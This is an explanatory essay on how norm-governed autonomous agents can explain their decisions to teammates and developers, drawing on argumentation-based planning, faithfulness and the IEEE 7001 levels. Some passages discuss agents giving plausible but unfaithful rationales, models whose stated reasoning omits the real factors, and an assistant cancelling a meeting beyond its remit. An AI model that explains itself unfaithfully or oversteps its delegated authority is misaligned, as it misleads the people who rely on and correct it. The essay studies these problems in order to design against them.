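# Explaining an autonomous agent's decisions to human teammates and developers when the agent is bound by norms

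## Agents, norms and the two people who ask why

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Many agents also work under norms, which are rules that oblige or forbid an action under stated conditions and that the agent can break. A self-driving car has a destination to reach and a speed limit to keep. Eventually an agent cannot reach all its goals and keep all its norms, so it drops a goal or breaks a norm, and somebody asks why. Research on how to answer draws on automated planning, logic, the philosophy of reasons and debugging. The answers are meant for the person who works alongside the agent and the developer who has to fix it.

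### Goals, plans and norms

*Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) specifies what practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do, as opposed to what is true) involves when norms apply. Its example is a software agent that draws up plans for the people in charge of an earthquake response. The agent has two goals, to run a hospital and to organise a camp for survivors. Each goal is a set of facts that must all hold at once over some period. For the hospital, these are medics on site and access to water and medicines. The agent changes facts through actions, each with preconditions, a duration and effects that occur only when the action ends.

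A plan is a timed sequence of actions that reaches at least one of the agent's goals. A conventional planner has a single goal and either reaches it or fails. Here, a plan that opens the hospital but leaves the camp goal unmet still counts as a plan, so it makes sense to ask the agent why it dropped that goal.

A norm in this model has four parts: its type (obligation or prohibition), the action that activates it, the action it requires or forbids, and a deadline. If the activating action starts at time *t* and lasts *d* time units, and the deadline is *dl*, the norm applies from *t* + *d* to *t* + *d* + *dl*. The agent complies with an obligation by starting the target action during that period, and with a prohibition by not starting it then. Otherwise it violates the norm. For example, one earthquake norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock. If detection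 starts at time 4 and takes one unit, the norm applies from 5 to 8, so an agent that starts building at 6 violates it, but an agent can wait until 9 and comply.

A norm conflict arises when the agent cannot comply with one norm without breaking another or giving up a goal. In the earthquake case, whether two of the norms conflict depends on timing. The second norm obliges the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting contamination, and the third forbids it to stop within three units of building a shelter. If the agent detects contamination just as it builds the shelter, the two-unit window falls entirely within the three-unit ban, and the agent cannot satisfy both norms. If it detects contamination two units later, it can wait for the ban to end and still stop the water in time. A norm can also conflict with a goal, either by requiring an action that undoes one of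 the facts in the goal or by forbidding the only action that would bring one about.

A normative multi-agent system is a group of agents, possibly including humans, that act under a set of norms. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, report the definition that a workshop of specialists agreed on. Under this definition, the system must have mechanisms to represent, communicate, modify and enforce norms, to deliberate about them, and to detect when agents break or fulfil them. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that the field studies norms of any content, moral or not, and that complying with them makes an agent "moral" only if somebody has stipulated that the norms are moral.

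The field developed around agents whose builders decide how norms work inside them. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that its usual definition of how a norm emerges does not carry over to language models, because it assumes a mechanism that the experimenter designed, and a language model's mechanism may be unknown. This also makes explanation harder, because a developer can look up a rule that a colleague wrote, but there may be no written rule behind a habit that a model acquired in training.

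### Why designers let agents break norms

Designers can bind an agent to norms in two ways. Under *regimentation*, norms are hard constraints that the agent cannot violate. Under *enforcement*, they are soft constraints that the agent can violate, but it then incurs a penalty or loses a reward. A railway regiments its ticket rule if it locks the station gates to passengers without tickets, and enforces the rule if it leaves the gates open and fines those passengers. The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) uses the ticket case as an example of two linked norms, one that requires a ticket and another that requires a fine if the first is violated. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), the enforcer may be a central authority, a few agents that act as police, or the agent itself.

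Regimentation guarantees compliance, and it must be the right choice for some actions. But it requires either a physical barrier or direct control over the agent's program, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) calls regimenting all actions "often difficult or impossible".

The more important reason is that the people who write norms cannot foresee every case. Boella and colleagues describe norms as general directives that do not cover every case and can conflict with other norms. They conclude that agents should be able to decide whether to comply, for instance when circumstances differ from those the norm was made for. Norms also often come from different authorities, each regulating a different part of the agent's behaviour, so nobody may have checked them against each other. Shams and colleagues note that when a planner treats norms as unbreakable and cannot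 resolve a conflict, planning fails. In an earthquake, that failure would leave the responders with no advice.

*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) gives a human example of the same point. A man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital speeds, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, while taking care not to hit anyone. Most people would want him to be able to do this, but a car with regimented traffic rules would wait at every red light.

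There is also an engineering argument. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) quotes the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa, who complained that specifications often just rule out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to specify what should happen if it occurs anyway.

An agent that can break norms will face more questions, and harder ones, than an agent that cannot. In an earlier version of the earthquake case, *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) values the hospital at 25 units and sets the penalty for failing to stop the water after detecting poison at 10. On those figures alone, an agent that could keep the hospital open only by leaving suspect water running would leave it running. The figures may be wrong, or the choice may be defensible, but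 the responders will certainly want to question it. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) observes that people mostly ask for explanations of events they find unusual, and that a broken norm is one such event.

### The office example

In 2016 Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, set out a smaller case, in which the agent is in the position of an office worker. It has three goals:

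- to join a strike, which means being a union member, staying away from the office and attending no meeting;
- to submit a report, which means being at the office with the report finalised;
- to earn a certificate, which means paying a course fee, taking a theory test and attending an interview.

Four norms apply, each activated by something the agent does:

- **Meeting duty:** if it takes company funding, it must attend a meeting within two time units.
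- **Office ban:** if it takes maternity leave, it must not go to the office for six time units.
- **Meeting ban:** if it takes maternity leave, it must not attend the meeting for six time units.
- **Interview duty:** if it takes the theory test, it must attend the interview within two time units.

The agent cannot combine the strike with the report, because the strike requires it to stay out of the office and the report requires it to be there. It also cannot attend the meeting and the interview at the same time. It has only two recorded preferences: the report over the office ban, and the interview duty over the meeting duty. It has four candidate plans.

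| Plan | Goals reached | Norms activated | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | report | meeting duty | none |
| 2 | report, certificate | meeting duty, interview duty | meeting duty |
| 3 | report, certificate | all four | meeting duty, office ban |
| 4 | strike, certificate | all four | meeting duty |

The agent carries out plan 4, which ties with plan 2 for first place under the method of Shams and colleagues. It goes on strike, earns the certificate, never submits the report and misses the meeting. A colleague who expected it at the meeting asks, "Why did you miss the meeting?" The developer, reading the log, asks, "Why did it drop the report?"

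### The teammate and the developer

Shams and colleagues name human-agent teams and debugging as the two situations in which people need to understand why an agent selected an action or a plan. A human-agent team is a group of people and agents who depend on each other to finish a shared task. The teammate asks during the task because she needs the answer to decide what to do next, such as whether to hold the meeting without the agent, move it, or report on the funding herself. She also asks questions like "Will you be at the next one?", "Why are you going this way instead of the usual way?", and "Do I still need to wait for you?"

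She may know very little about how the agent works, and how much she can see or change depends on her role. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish supervisors, operators, peers and bystanders. They also find that current agent systems, built by connecting language models to tools, often do not specify who is responsible for a subtask or how the plan should change when a participant cannot meet an obligation. In their example, a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar may reschedule a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps not cancel an important meeting. If it cancels one, the user is in much the same position as the colleague in the office.

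The developer wants to know whether the surprising behaviour is a fault. Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, makes the link directly: a defect usually comes to light because the program does something unexpected, so locating it requires an explanation of why the program did that. Agent programs make this harder than usual. They run several activities at once, in surroundings that change, and many have built-in routines for recovering from failure, so an action may be the agent's second or third attempt at something. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, sorts the developer's questions into four main types:

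- Why did you do this step?
- Why did you not do that one?
- Why did you believe this?
- Why did you not believe that?

The last two have no obvious counterpart in the teammate's list, and they matter a great deal for finding faults. The agent in the office may have dropped the report because it wrongly believed it was a union member, in which case its reasoning was sound but its information was wrong. Or the information may be right and a preference missing. Nothing in the example ranks the strike against the report, and plans 2 and 4 tie. A developer who learns this could reasonably decide that the tie is the bug, because somebody should have told the agent whether the strike or the report matters more.

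In practice, the same methods can serve both audiences. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applies techniques for debugging agent programs to explanations for the end users of robots. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a single question-and-answer procedure for both purposes. A person asks why the agent did or did not act, and the exchange continues until it reveals where the person's understanding of events differs from the agent's record. A teammate usually then corrects her understanding, while a developer has to consider whether hers was right and the program wrong.

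### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

An explanation gives the reasons why the agent did what it did, while a justification gives the reasons why the choice was acceptable and names the goals, norms or values it upheld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a similar distinction that philosophers make between motivating reasons, which guide a person in acting, and normative reasons, which a well-informed and impartial observer would see as favouring the action.

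In the office, "the interview was at the same time, and the agent puts the interview duty first" explains the missed meeting. "It could not keep both duties, and the interview was the more important one" justifies it. The two answers are similar because the agent decided by ranking its duties. They diverge when the ranking is bad or when something other than a norm caused the behaviour. A flat battery, for example, would explain the absence without showing that the agent had chosen well. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (2013) discusses a supplier who fails to deliver parts. The supplier can justify this only on normative grounds: there was no commitment to deliver, the buyer had not paid on time, or an emergency prevented delivery.

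The kind of answer an agent gives can affect whether it is sanctioned. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) study agents that have to account for their conduct to others. They adopt a three-phase description of accountability from research on public administration: the agent reports what it did, then answers questions and defends its actions, and then receives a judgement that may include a sanction. An agent that can point to mitigating circumstances may avoid the sanction, which gives it, or its designer, a motive to find the best-sounding reason available.

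We therefore need a third notion, the faithful explanation, which cites the considerations that actually produced the decision. A justification may not be faithful, since a choice can be good for reasons that played no part in it. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. There are excellent reasons that would justify the donation, but they do not explain it. Langley argues that only genuine insight into why the agent acted should count as an explanation, and that plausible rationalisations after the event should not. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) similarly requires agents to be able to explain which norms they follow and how those norms guided their decisions. The difference between justification and faithful explanation is a practical problem with language models. Mirsky and colleagues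 warn that people may accept a fluent rationale that does not identify the real basis of a recommendation, and that the reasoning a model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer.

The dropped report shows how easily this happens, even in a small example. The explanation "The agent was on maternity leave, and the rules kept it out of the office" is true, because the office ban was in force and the agent complied with it. But the agent ranks the report above the ban, so the ban would not have stopped it from submitting the report. The strike stopped it, because the agent had to stay away from the office to strike and could only submit the report there. A teammate who accepted the explanation would wait six time units for the ban to lapse and then expect the report. A developer who accepted it would delete the ban, run the agent again, and find that it could still choose the strike.

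## What explaining a decision requires of an agent's reasoning

Shams and colleagues argue that explaining an agent's choice to human teammates and developers "requires a transparent reasoning mechanism, rather than the numerical utilities" of some earlier designs. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Reasoning is transparent when people can inspect its steps and state its reasons in terms they understand.

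This leaves some steps out. With those filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Teammates and developers need to know why the agent chose its plan.
2. The answer must cite the considerations that decided the choice.
3. A single number merges those considerations, so nobody can recover them from it.
4. The agent's reasoning must therefore keep its goals, its norms and the conflicts between them apart.

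If the argument is sound, a developer cannot build an agent that simply maximises a number and add the explanations later.

### Who needs to know why

Not every autonomous machine has to explain its decisions. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on transparency and applies it to an imaginary robot that vacuums hospital floors. The paper specifies a manual and an interactive guide for users. It includes no way to ask the robot "why?" because the robot has only a few behaviours, and its lights and sounds show which one it is carrying out.

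The need for explanation grows with the number of things an agent has to weigh. Shams, in *Normative Practical Reasoning*, an early outline of the same research, notes that conflicts among goals, plans and norms can make an agent's decisions very complicated to explain, especially to non-experts. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) adds that, beyond teamwork and debugging, people need reasons when they have to accept or reject a decision, or check that it was safe, fair or legal. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) similarly argues that a certified system may have to account for its choices after an accident or a near miss. The first premise therefore looks sound for agents that can break norms.

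### Whether the answer must cite what decided the choice

An explanation that names something irrelevant, as with the office ban, misleads teammates when they make later predictions and developers when they make repairs. The premise therefore holds for both, even though a teammate who asks "Will you be at the next meeting?" needs a correct prediction and may not care where it comes from.

Because Langley insists on genuine insight, he concludes that agents should decide in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". This requirement would exclude most agents built on language models.

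Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, accept a weaker standard so that they can explain such agents at all. Their program uses only the trace, the stored record of what the agent did and what its tools returned. It splits the user's goal into separate requirements, then checks at each step whether the agent treats a requirement as settled in its next action and whether anything in the trace supports that. For example, it would flag a mismatch if an assistant confirmed a new meeting time but the trace contained no reply from the other participant. Human and automated evaluators judged the resulting accounts more faithful to the trace than those of a language model simply given the trace and asked to explain it.

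This catches a real class of faults, but it cannot show why the assistant went ahead without a reply if the trace does not contain the reason. Finding that reason still requires the second premise.

### Whether a number hides the reasons

In the earthquake example, the hospital is worth 25 and the water penalty is 10, so merging them gives a plan that includes both a score of 15. A plan that reached one goal worth 15 and broke no norm would also score 15, so someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether the agent left suspect water running.

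This is a good argument against keeping only the total, but it does not fit the design that Shams and colleagues cite as an example of numerical utilities. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with separate sets of rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each rule has an integer that gives its place in a queue, not its value. The agent starts from its observations and applies belief rules until no more apply. It then applies one rule from the next set in the queue, returns to its belief rules, and continues until no rule applies. A rule applies only if its condition holds and its conclusion does not contradict what the agent has already accepted, so an early rule can block later rules that conflict with it.

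In one of Broersen and colleagues' examples, a man is obliged to visit his mother-in-law at the weekend but already plans to go to a conference. A "simple-minded" agent puts intentions before obligations, so it goes to the conference. An agent that puts obligations first makes the visit. In both cases, a developer can explain the decision from the order of the rules. The integers that set this order don't include a reason for it, and neither does a bare preference for one norm over another, such as the agent in the office has. Broersen and colleagues allow a designer to build the desires component around expected utility, but the version they specify uses logical rules.

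Even an agent that adds up numbers can preserve its reasons if it records what each number is for. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a nurse-scheduling agent that minimises penalties, each attached to a named policy. Assigning one nurse to a shift that needs three adds a penalty of 5 plus the shortfall of 2, and separating a nurse's weekly days off adds a penalty of 3. A person can therefore find out which policy an alternative schedule would have broken.

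Numbers also have an advantage in explaining trade-offs. Langley notes that numeric functions show how a plan handles them, while goals give a chain of actions an explicit end point. An agent that only ranks the interview above the meeting cannot tell a colleague how close the decision was. Even the method of Shams and colleagues uses a count when two justified plans (plans whose supporting arguments survive all attacks) reach the same goals and the agent has no preferences. It then picks the plan that breaks fewer norms, and this count merges the norms into one number, as a sum of penalties does.

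The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent must keep each consideration identifiable and record how it compared them. The agent may still use numbers to make the comparison.

It is also unclear whether a program must represent goals and norms differently. Langley suggests that designers could encode norms as a type of goal. If this works, an agent that can follow norms and explain how it pursues goals would need no additional mechanism to justify itself. He proposes testing this hypothesis by adding each ability to an agent separately, merging them, and checking whether the agent then gives acceptable explanations in terms of norms. Even if he is right, the program would have to label which goals are norms, because a colleague may want to know whether the agent broke a duty or only changed its plans.

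### Seven requirements

Even the weaker conclusion requires the following seven things of an agent's reasoning. An agent that lacks any one of them will be unable to answer at least one reasonable question.

The agent needs **explicit reasons** for its decisions. If a colleague asks "Which rule kept you from the meeting?", an agent whose behaviour comes entirely from a trained network may have no rule to name. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* meets this requirement with norms written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The agent cites those same rules when it explains itself in ordinary English.

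Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose robots in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and machine learning handles narrower tasks, such as classifying images. A BDI agent has explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has adopted). This design can leave the agent's explanations incomplete. If the vision software wrongly reports an obstacle, the agent can cite its belief in the obstacle but may be unable to explain why it holds that belief. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator the image so that she can check it herself.

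**Faithfulness** matters for questions such as "Would you have submitted the report if the office ban had not applied?" An agent that composes explanations separately from its decisions can answer incorrectly, even if everything it has told the colleague so far is true. The obvious safeguard is for the explaining software to read the same beliefs, goals and rankings that the agent used to decide. If that is impossible, *From Features to Actions* (2026) recommends linking each stated intention to the action, tool output and change of state that followed, so that people can see where the agent's conduct differed from what it said.

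The agent must also keep a record of its **rejected alternatives**. "Why did you join the strike instead of submitting the report?" is a contrastive question ("why this instead of that?"), and a record of the chosen plan alone does not answer it. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) want agents to state which alternatives they considered, what they expected from each and why they selected one. A developer can use this list to distinguish two faults that look identical from outside. An agent that generated plan 2 but passed over it probably has a fault in its preferences, while one that never generated plan 2 has a fault in its planner.

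The agent also needs a record of **conflicts and priorities**, because a list of alternatives does not show why it could not do everything. To answer "Couldn't you have gone to both?", it needs to know that the meeting and the interview were at the same time, and to answer "Why did the interview win?", it needs the ranking. Shams and colleagues criticise an earlier method by their co-author Nir Oren because it leaves the conflicts implicit, although it can explain why an agent prefers one course of action to another. To connect a broken norm to the goal that breaking it served, somebody would have to examine every course of action that reaches that goal.

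A single ranking can change which plan an agent can justify. Shams and colleagues compare four earthquake plans. With no preferences, the best plan runs the hospital and organises the camp but breaks the ban on stopping the water. If the agent ranks that ban above the hospital goal, the only justified plan organises the camp and breaks no norm, but leaves the hospital goal unmet. The answer to a responder who asks "Why is there no hospital?" needs to include that ranking.

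An agent needs a **stored trace** to answer "Why did you turn back this morning?", because its beliefs may have changed since. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C. Somebody may have moved the obstacle by the time the operator asks why. Their architecture therefore sends all information through a "Central Executive", which contains the BDI agent and an Explainer that stores the sensor readings, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan those beliefs triggered and why.

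Explaining a decision requires a record of the agent's reasons as well as of events. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose event recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why. This problem grows over a long task, because an agent's earlier decisions influence its later reasoning. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that root causes are difficult to identify afterwards without a record of what caused what.

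A trace records only what happened, so to ask about something that didn't, people must be able to run the agent's reasoning on a **hypothetical case**. In the waste store, an inspector might ask the rover "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" when she knows that Waypoint X is too close to a drum and wants to confirm that the rover will refuse. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run", in which the Explainer passes the instruction to the agent, the agent evaluates it, and the Explainer reports what prevented the agent from selecting a plan. Developers would probably have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle to permit this, and the architecture was still a design when Luckcuck and colleagues described it. Merhout and Inclezan implemented a related idea in a program that constructs a case in which the agent did not make the decision in question and looks for the penalties that result.

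If an agent can break norms, one refusal in a dry run is weak evidence that it will refuse in other cases. The rover might keep its distance from the drum on an ordinary patrol but approach it when a more important goal is at stake. To discover this, the inspector would have to include that goal in the hypothetical case, and she may not think of it. Luckcuck and colleagues point to a complementary technique, in which software exhaustively checks whether a BDI agent's program has a given property, such as never choosing a forbidden route.

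Lastly, the agent must **adjust the detail to the listener**. A printout of every belief is a poor reply to "Do I still need to wait for you?" Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, generate accounts at three levels of abstraction from the same log:

- **Implementation level**, for developers: each reasoning cycle, each change of belief and the state of every goal, in the terms of the programming language.
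- **Knowledge level**, for designers: first-person statements about beliefs, desires and intentions, which the tool derives from patterns of lower-level events.
- **Domain level**, for users and experts in the field: the behaviour in terms of the job, such as a high temperature in a room.

Yan and colleagues limited this first study to the behaviour of individual agents. They recognise norms as part of a separate, organisational dimension, which their accounts do not yet cover. The tool would therefore have to be extended to answer a colleague who asked about the missed meeting.

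### Langley's account of explainable agency

Langley and his co-authors arrived at a similar list from a different starting point. Langley and colleagues had in mind a military robot that completes a mission and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They require four abilities:

- to explain the decisions it made while planning;
- to report what it did, at different levels of abstraction;
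- to explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted;
- to communicate all this in concepts that people find familiar.

To support these, they ask for explicit representations of choices and criteria, an episodic memory of the agent's own past experiences, and a way to extract answers from it. They also want the agent to discuss what it would have done in other situations. This covers most of the seven requirements.

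It also covers changes of plan, which teammates often ask about. Shams and colleagues explain only the choice of a complete plan. Suppose the interviewer in the office example cancels at the last minute, and the agent cannot get back in time for the meeting. Comparing the four original plans would not explain why the agent attended neither the interview nor the meeting. The agent would have to recount what it expected, what happened instead and what it then tried to do.

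The 2017 account contains little on norms or on how to tell real reasons from rationalisations. Langley addressed both in 2019. He also separated the memory tasks of generating, storing, retrieving and communicating an explanation's content. Retrieval deserves separate attention because a complete record is of little use if the agent cannot find the entry that answers the question.

He leaves some problems with norms open, and a record of conflicts and priorities would not solve them all. One is how to represent mitigating factors, which make a violation more acceptable without making it less serious. For example, a passenger's ruptured appendix makes running a red light more acceptable but no safer. If the agent represents the emergency simply by lowering the importance of the traffic rule, its explanation will wrongly present the violation as less serious.

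### The levels in IEEE 7001

The IEEE Standards Association published IEEE 7001 in 2021 for five groups who need transparency for different reasons: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues give short versions of the draft levels for robots, including these two scales.

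| Level | For end users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | an interactive visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | a "why did you just do that?" function | a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
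| 4 | a "what would you do if…?" function | a log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | not defined | tools to visualise the log |

The scales place several of the seven requirements at different levels. The scale for users puts explanations of past actions at level 3 and hypothetical questions at level 4. The scale for investigators includes a record of reasons only at level 4. Winfield and colleagues note that logging reasons requires access to a robot's internal control processes, which its programming interface does not normally provide.

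The draft defines transparency as an honest transfer of information relevant to the causes of a decision, so a made-up rationale would not qualify. But the scales are independent, so a robot could answer "why?" for its user while keeping no log of reasons for an investigator to check the answer against. The minimum is also low, since a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, which a user manual can achieve. The drafters expected designers to aim higher where an ethical risk assessment shows that more is at stake.

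The draft has no scale for developers and treats them as people who apply the standard rather than people who need transparency themselves. The investigators' scale is the nearest substitute, and a developer would need level 4 of it to find out why the agent dropped the report.

### Where the teammate and the developer pull apart

The IEEE 7001 working group debated whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should interpret it for the reader. An interpretation is easier to use, but it can introduce errors or bias. Teammates and developers tend to prefer different options.

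| | Teammate | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | brief: the reason that affects her next step | complete: every belief, option and ranking that could be at fault |
| Timing | during the task, perhaps within seconds | usually after the task, from the trace |
| Vocabulary | the team's: meeting, interview, deadline | the program's: goals, rules, plan numbers |

Luckcuck and colleagues point out that in an emergency, a long explanation can use up time the operator needs to prevent an accident. They also doubt that explanations built on debugging features will suit people who are not software developers. This is still a practical problem, since Vineis and colleagues find that existing tools for analysing the traces of language-model agents mostly serve developers.

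The agent should record its reasoning in full for the developer and select from that record what to tell the teammate, because nobody can recover from a brief answer what the agent left out. In the office example, the colleague might hear only "The interview was at the same time and took priority." The developer would see the same fact alongside the four plans, the tie between plans 2 and 4, and the missing preference between the strike and the report.

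Users should still be able to get from a brief answer to the full record. Mirsky and colleagues argue that users must be able to identify an agent's assumptions, challenge its premises and understand how a challenge changes the conclusion. If the colleague replies that the interviewer had moved the appointment to Thursday, the agent has to find the belief she is disputing, correct it and redo the decision before it can tell her whether it should have attended the meeting.

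## Choosing a plan by argument and explaining it by dialogue

An agent can meet several of these requirements at once if it decides by formal argument. It builds an argument for each plan, goal and norm, records which arguments conflict, and works out which it can accept together. When a teammate asks why it dropped a goal, it names the accepted argument that ruled the goal out. It needs no separate program to compose a reason afterwards, and it can cite only goals and norms that it weighed.

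Shams and colleagues published the central version of this method in 2016, with a procedure for choosing a plan and a dialogue for explaining the choice. They proved that whenever the agent can justify a plan, it has an answer for every unmet goal and every broken norm. These proofs are the best argument for building the explanation into the decision.

### Arguments, attacks and labels

The method uses the general theory of argument from Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. Whether someone can accept an argument depends only on what attacks it, what attacks those attackers, and so on, regardless of the arguments' content.

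In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One says talks are impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The other replies that the refusal is mutual, so these two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then says the other government is a terrorist government. This would give his own government a good reason not to recognise it, so the new argument attacks the reply.

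The first speaker's two arguments now form an *admissible* set because they do not attack each other, and whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, one of them attacks that argument back. An admissible set is a *preferred extension* if no larger admissible set contains it.

Some frameworks have more than one preferred extension. For example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests he was. These two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, so a person can reasonably accept either one, but not both.

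Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic, in *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, describe the theory with three labels, which are easier to apply by hand:

- ***In*:** the agent accepts the argument. This requires every argument that attacks it to be *out*.
- ***Out*:** the agent rejects the argument. This requires at least one argument that attacks it to be *in*.
- ***Undecided*:** the agent takes no position.

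A labelling is *complete* if it also labels every argument *in* or *out* whenever these conditions allow. A complete labelling is *preferred* if no other complete labelling labels all the same arguments *in* and at least one more. Every complete labelling labels an unattacked argument *in* and everything that argument attacks *out*.

### The planning problem

Shams and colleagues write the agent's planning problem as *P* = (*FL*, *Δ*, *A*, *G*, *N*). *FL* is the set of facts that can be true or false, *Δ* is the set of facts that are true at the start, and *A*, *G* and *N* are the agent's timed actions, goals and norms.

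Time passes in whole units. The agent works out the state of the world at time *k* by taking the state at *k* − 1, deleting the facts that actions ending at *k* make false, and adding the facts that they make true. It repeats this until its last action ends, and can then check which goals it reached and which norms it broke.

Two actions can overlap unless they clash, meaning that a precondition or effect of one contradicts a precondition or effect of the other. In the earthquake case, the agent can only secure an area that stays evacuated, and building a shelter ends the evacuation, so it cannot do both at once. It can secure the area and then build.

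Besides reaching at least one goal, a plan has to start from *Δ*, keep each action's preconditions true while the action runs, and never run two clashing actions at the same time. In 2017 Shams and colleagues implemented a planner of this type in Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which the programmer describes a problem and a solver finds the solutions. They proved the planner sound and complete, meaning it returns only valid plans and misses none. Completeness matters for explanation because the agent can say that a goal was out of reach only if it has considered every plan.

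### Detecting conflicts

The agent next looks for conflicts among its goals and norms. The 2016 method has a separate test for each type.

| Conflict between | Test | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| two goals | One requires a fact that the other requires to be false. | The strike requires the agent to be away from the office, and the report requires it to be there. |
| a goal and an obligation | The required action makes false a fact that the goal needs, or makes true a fact that the goal rules out. | The meeting duty requires the agent to attend a meeting, and the strike requires it to attend none. |
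| a goal and a prohibition | The goal needs a fact that only the forbidden action can bring about. | The report requires the agent to be at the office, and the office ban forbids it to go. |
| two obligations | The two required actions clash, and one is in progress for the whole period in which the other is due. | The interview takes up all the time in which the agent could attend the meeting. |
| an obligation and a prohibition | The prohibition covers the whole period in which the same action is due. | The meeting ban lasts for as long as the meeting duty. |

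The agent can find conflicts that involve a goal from the definitions of its goals, norms and actions. Conflicts between two norms depend on the plan. Suppose the agent finishes arranging its company funding at time 3, so it must start the meeting at time 3 or 4. If the interview starts at 3 and lasts two units, it fills that period and the two duties conflict. If the interview lasts one unit, the agent could still go to the meeting at 4, so no conflict would excuse missing it.

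### Turning a plan into arguments

An *argument scheme* is a template for arguments of a particular kind, with a list of *critical questions* that identify how other arguments can attack it. Shams and colleagues use three schemes:

- **Plan:** from the initial state, the agent should carry out this sequence of actions, which reaches these goals and complies with these norms, although it breaks those.
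- **Goal:** this goal is feasible, so the agent should reach it. A goal is feasible if at least one plan reaches it.
- **Norm:** this plan activates the norm, so the agent should comply with it.

The agent builds a separate framework for every plan. Each contains the argument for that plan, an argument for every feasible goal, and an argument for every norm that the plan activates. Five critical questions then create the attacks:

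1. Does the plan leave a goal unmet? If so, the goal attacks the plan.
2. Does the plan break a norm? If so, the norm attacks the plan.
3. Do two goals conflict? If so, they attack each other.
4. Do a goal and a norm conflict? If so, they attack each other.
5. Do two norms conflict in this plan? If so, they attack each other.

A plan never attacks anything. Whether the agent accepts a plan depends on whether it can reject all the goals and norms that attack the plan, and it can only reject them by accepting other goals and norms.

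The agent's preferences affect which attacks succeed. Shams and colleagues call a successful attack a *defeat*. If the agent prefers one of two conflicting goals or norms, only the preferred one defeats the other. If it has no preference, each defeats the other and the agent can accept either.

Attacks against a plan always succeed, whatever the agent's preferences. When two goals conflict, they *rebut* each other in the terminology of argumentation. Each gives a reason against what the other supports, so it makes sense to ask which matters more. An unmet goal or a broken norm instead *undercuts* the plan by challenging the step from the plan's merits to the conclusion that the agent should carry it out. The agent also ranks only goals and norms, so it has no preference between plans to appeal to. To excuse a broken norm, it has to find a goal or another norm that conflicts with the broken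 one.

### Choosing the best justified plan

A plan is justified if its argument is *in* under at least one preferred labelling of its framework. This approach is credulous because one acceptable point of view is enough. A sceptical agent would accept only what it cannot reasonably avoid accepting, and would leave both arguments about Nixon undecided.

That caution suits questions of fact, but an agent that has to act needs to choose. In a later version of the method, Shams and colleagues argue that when two goals conflict and nothing decides between them, the agent should be able to choose either one instead of rejecting both. The office example supports this view. Nothing ranks the strike against the report, so a sceptical agent would leave both undecided and could not justify any of its four plans.

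An agent with several justified plans first compares the goals they reach. If these are equally good, it compares the norms they break.

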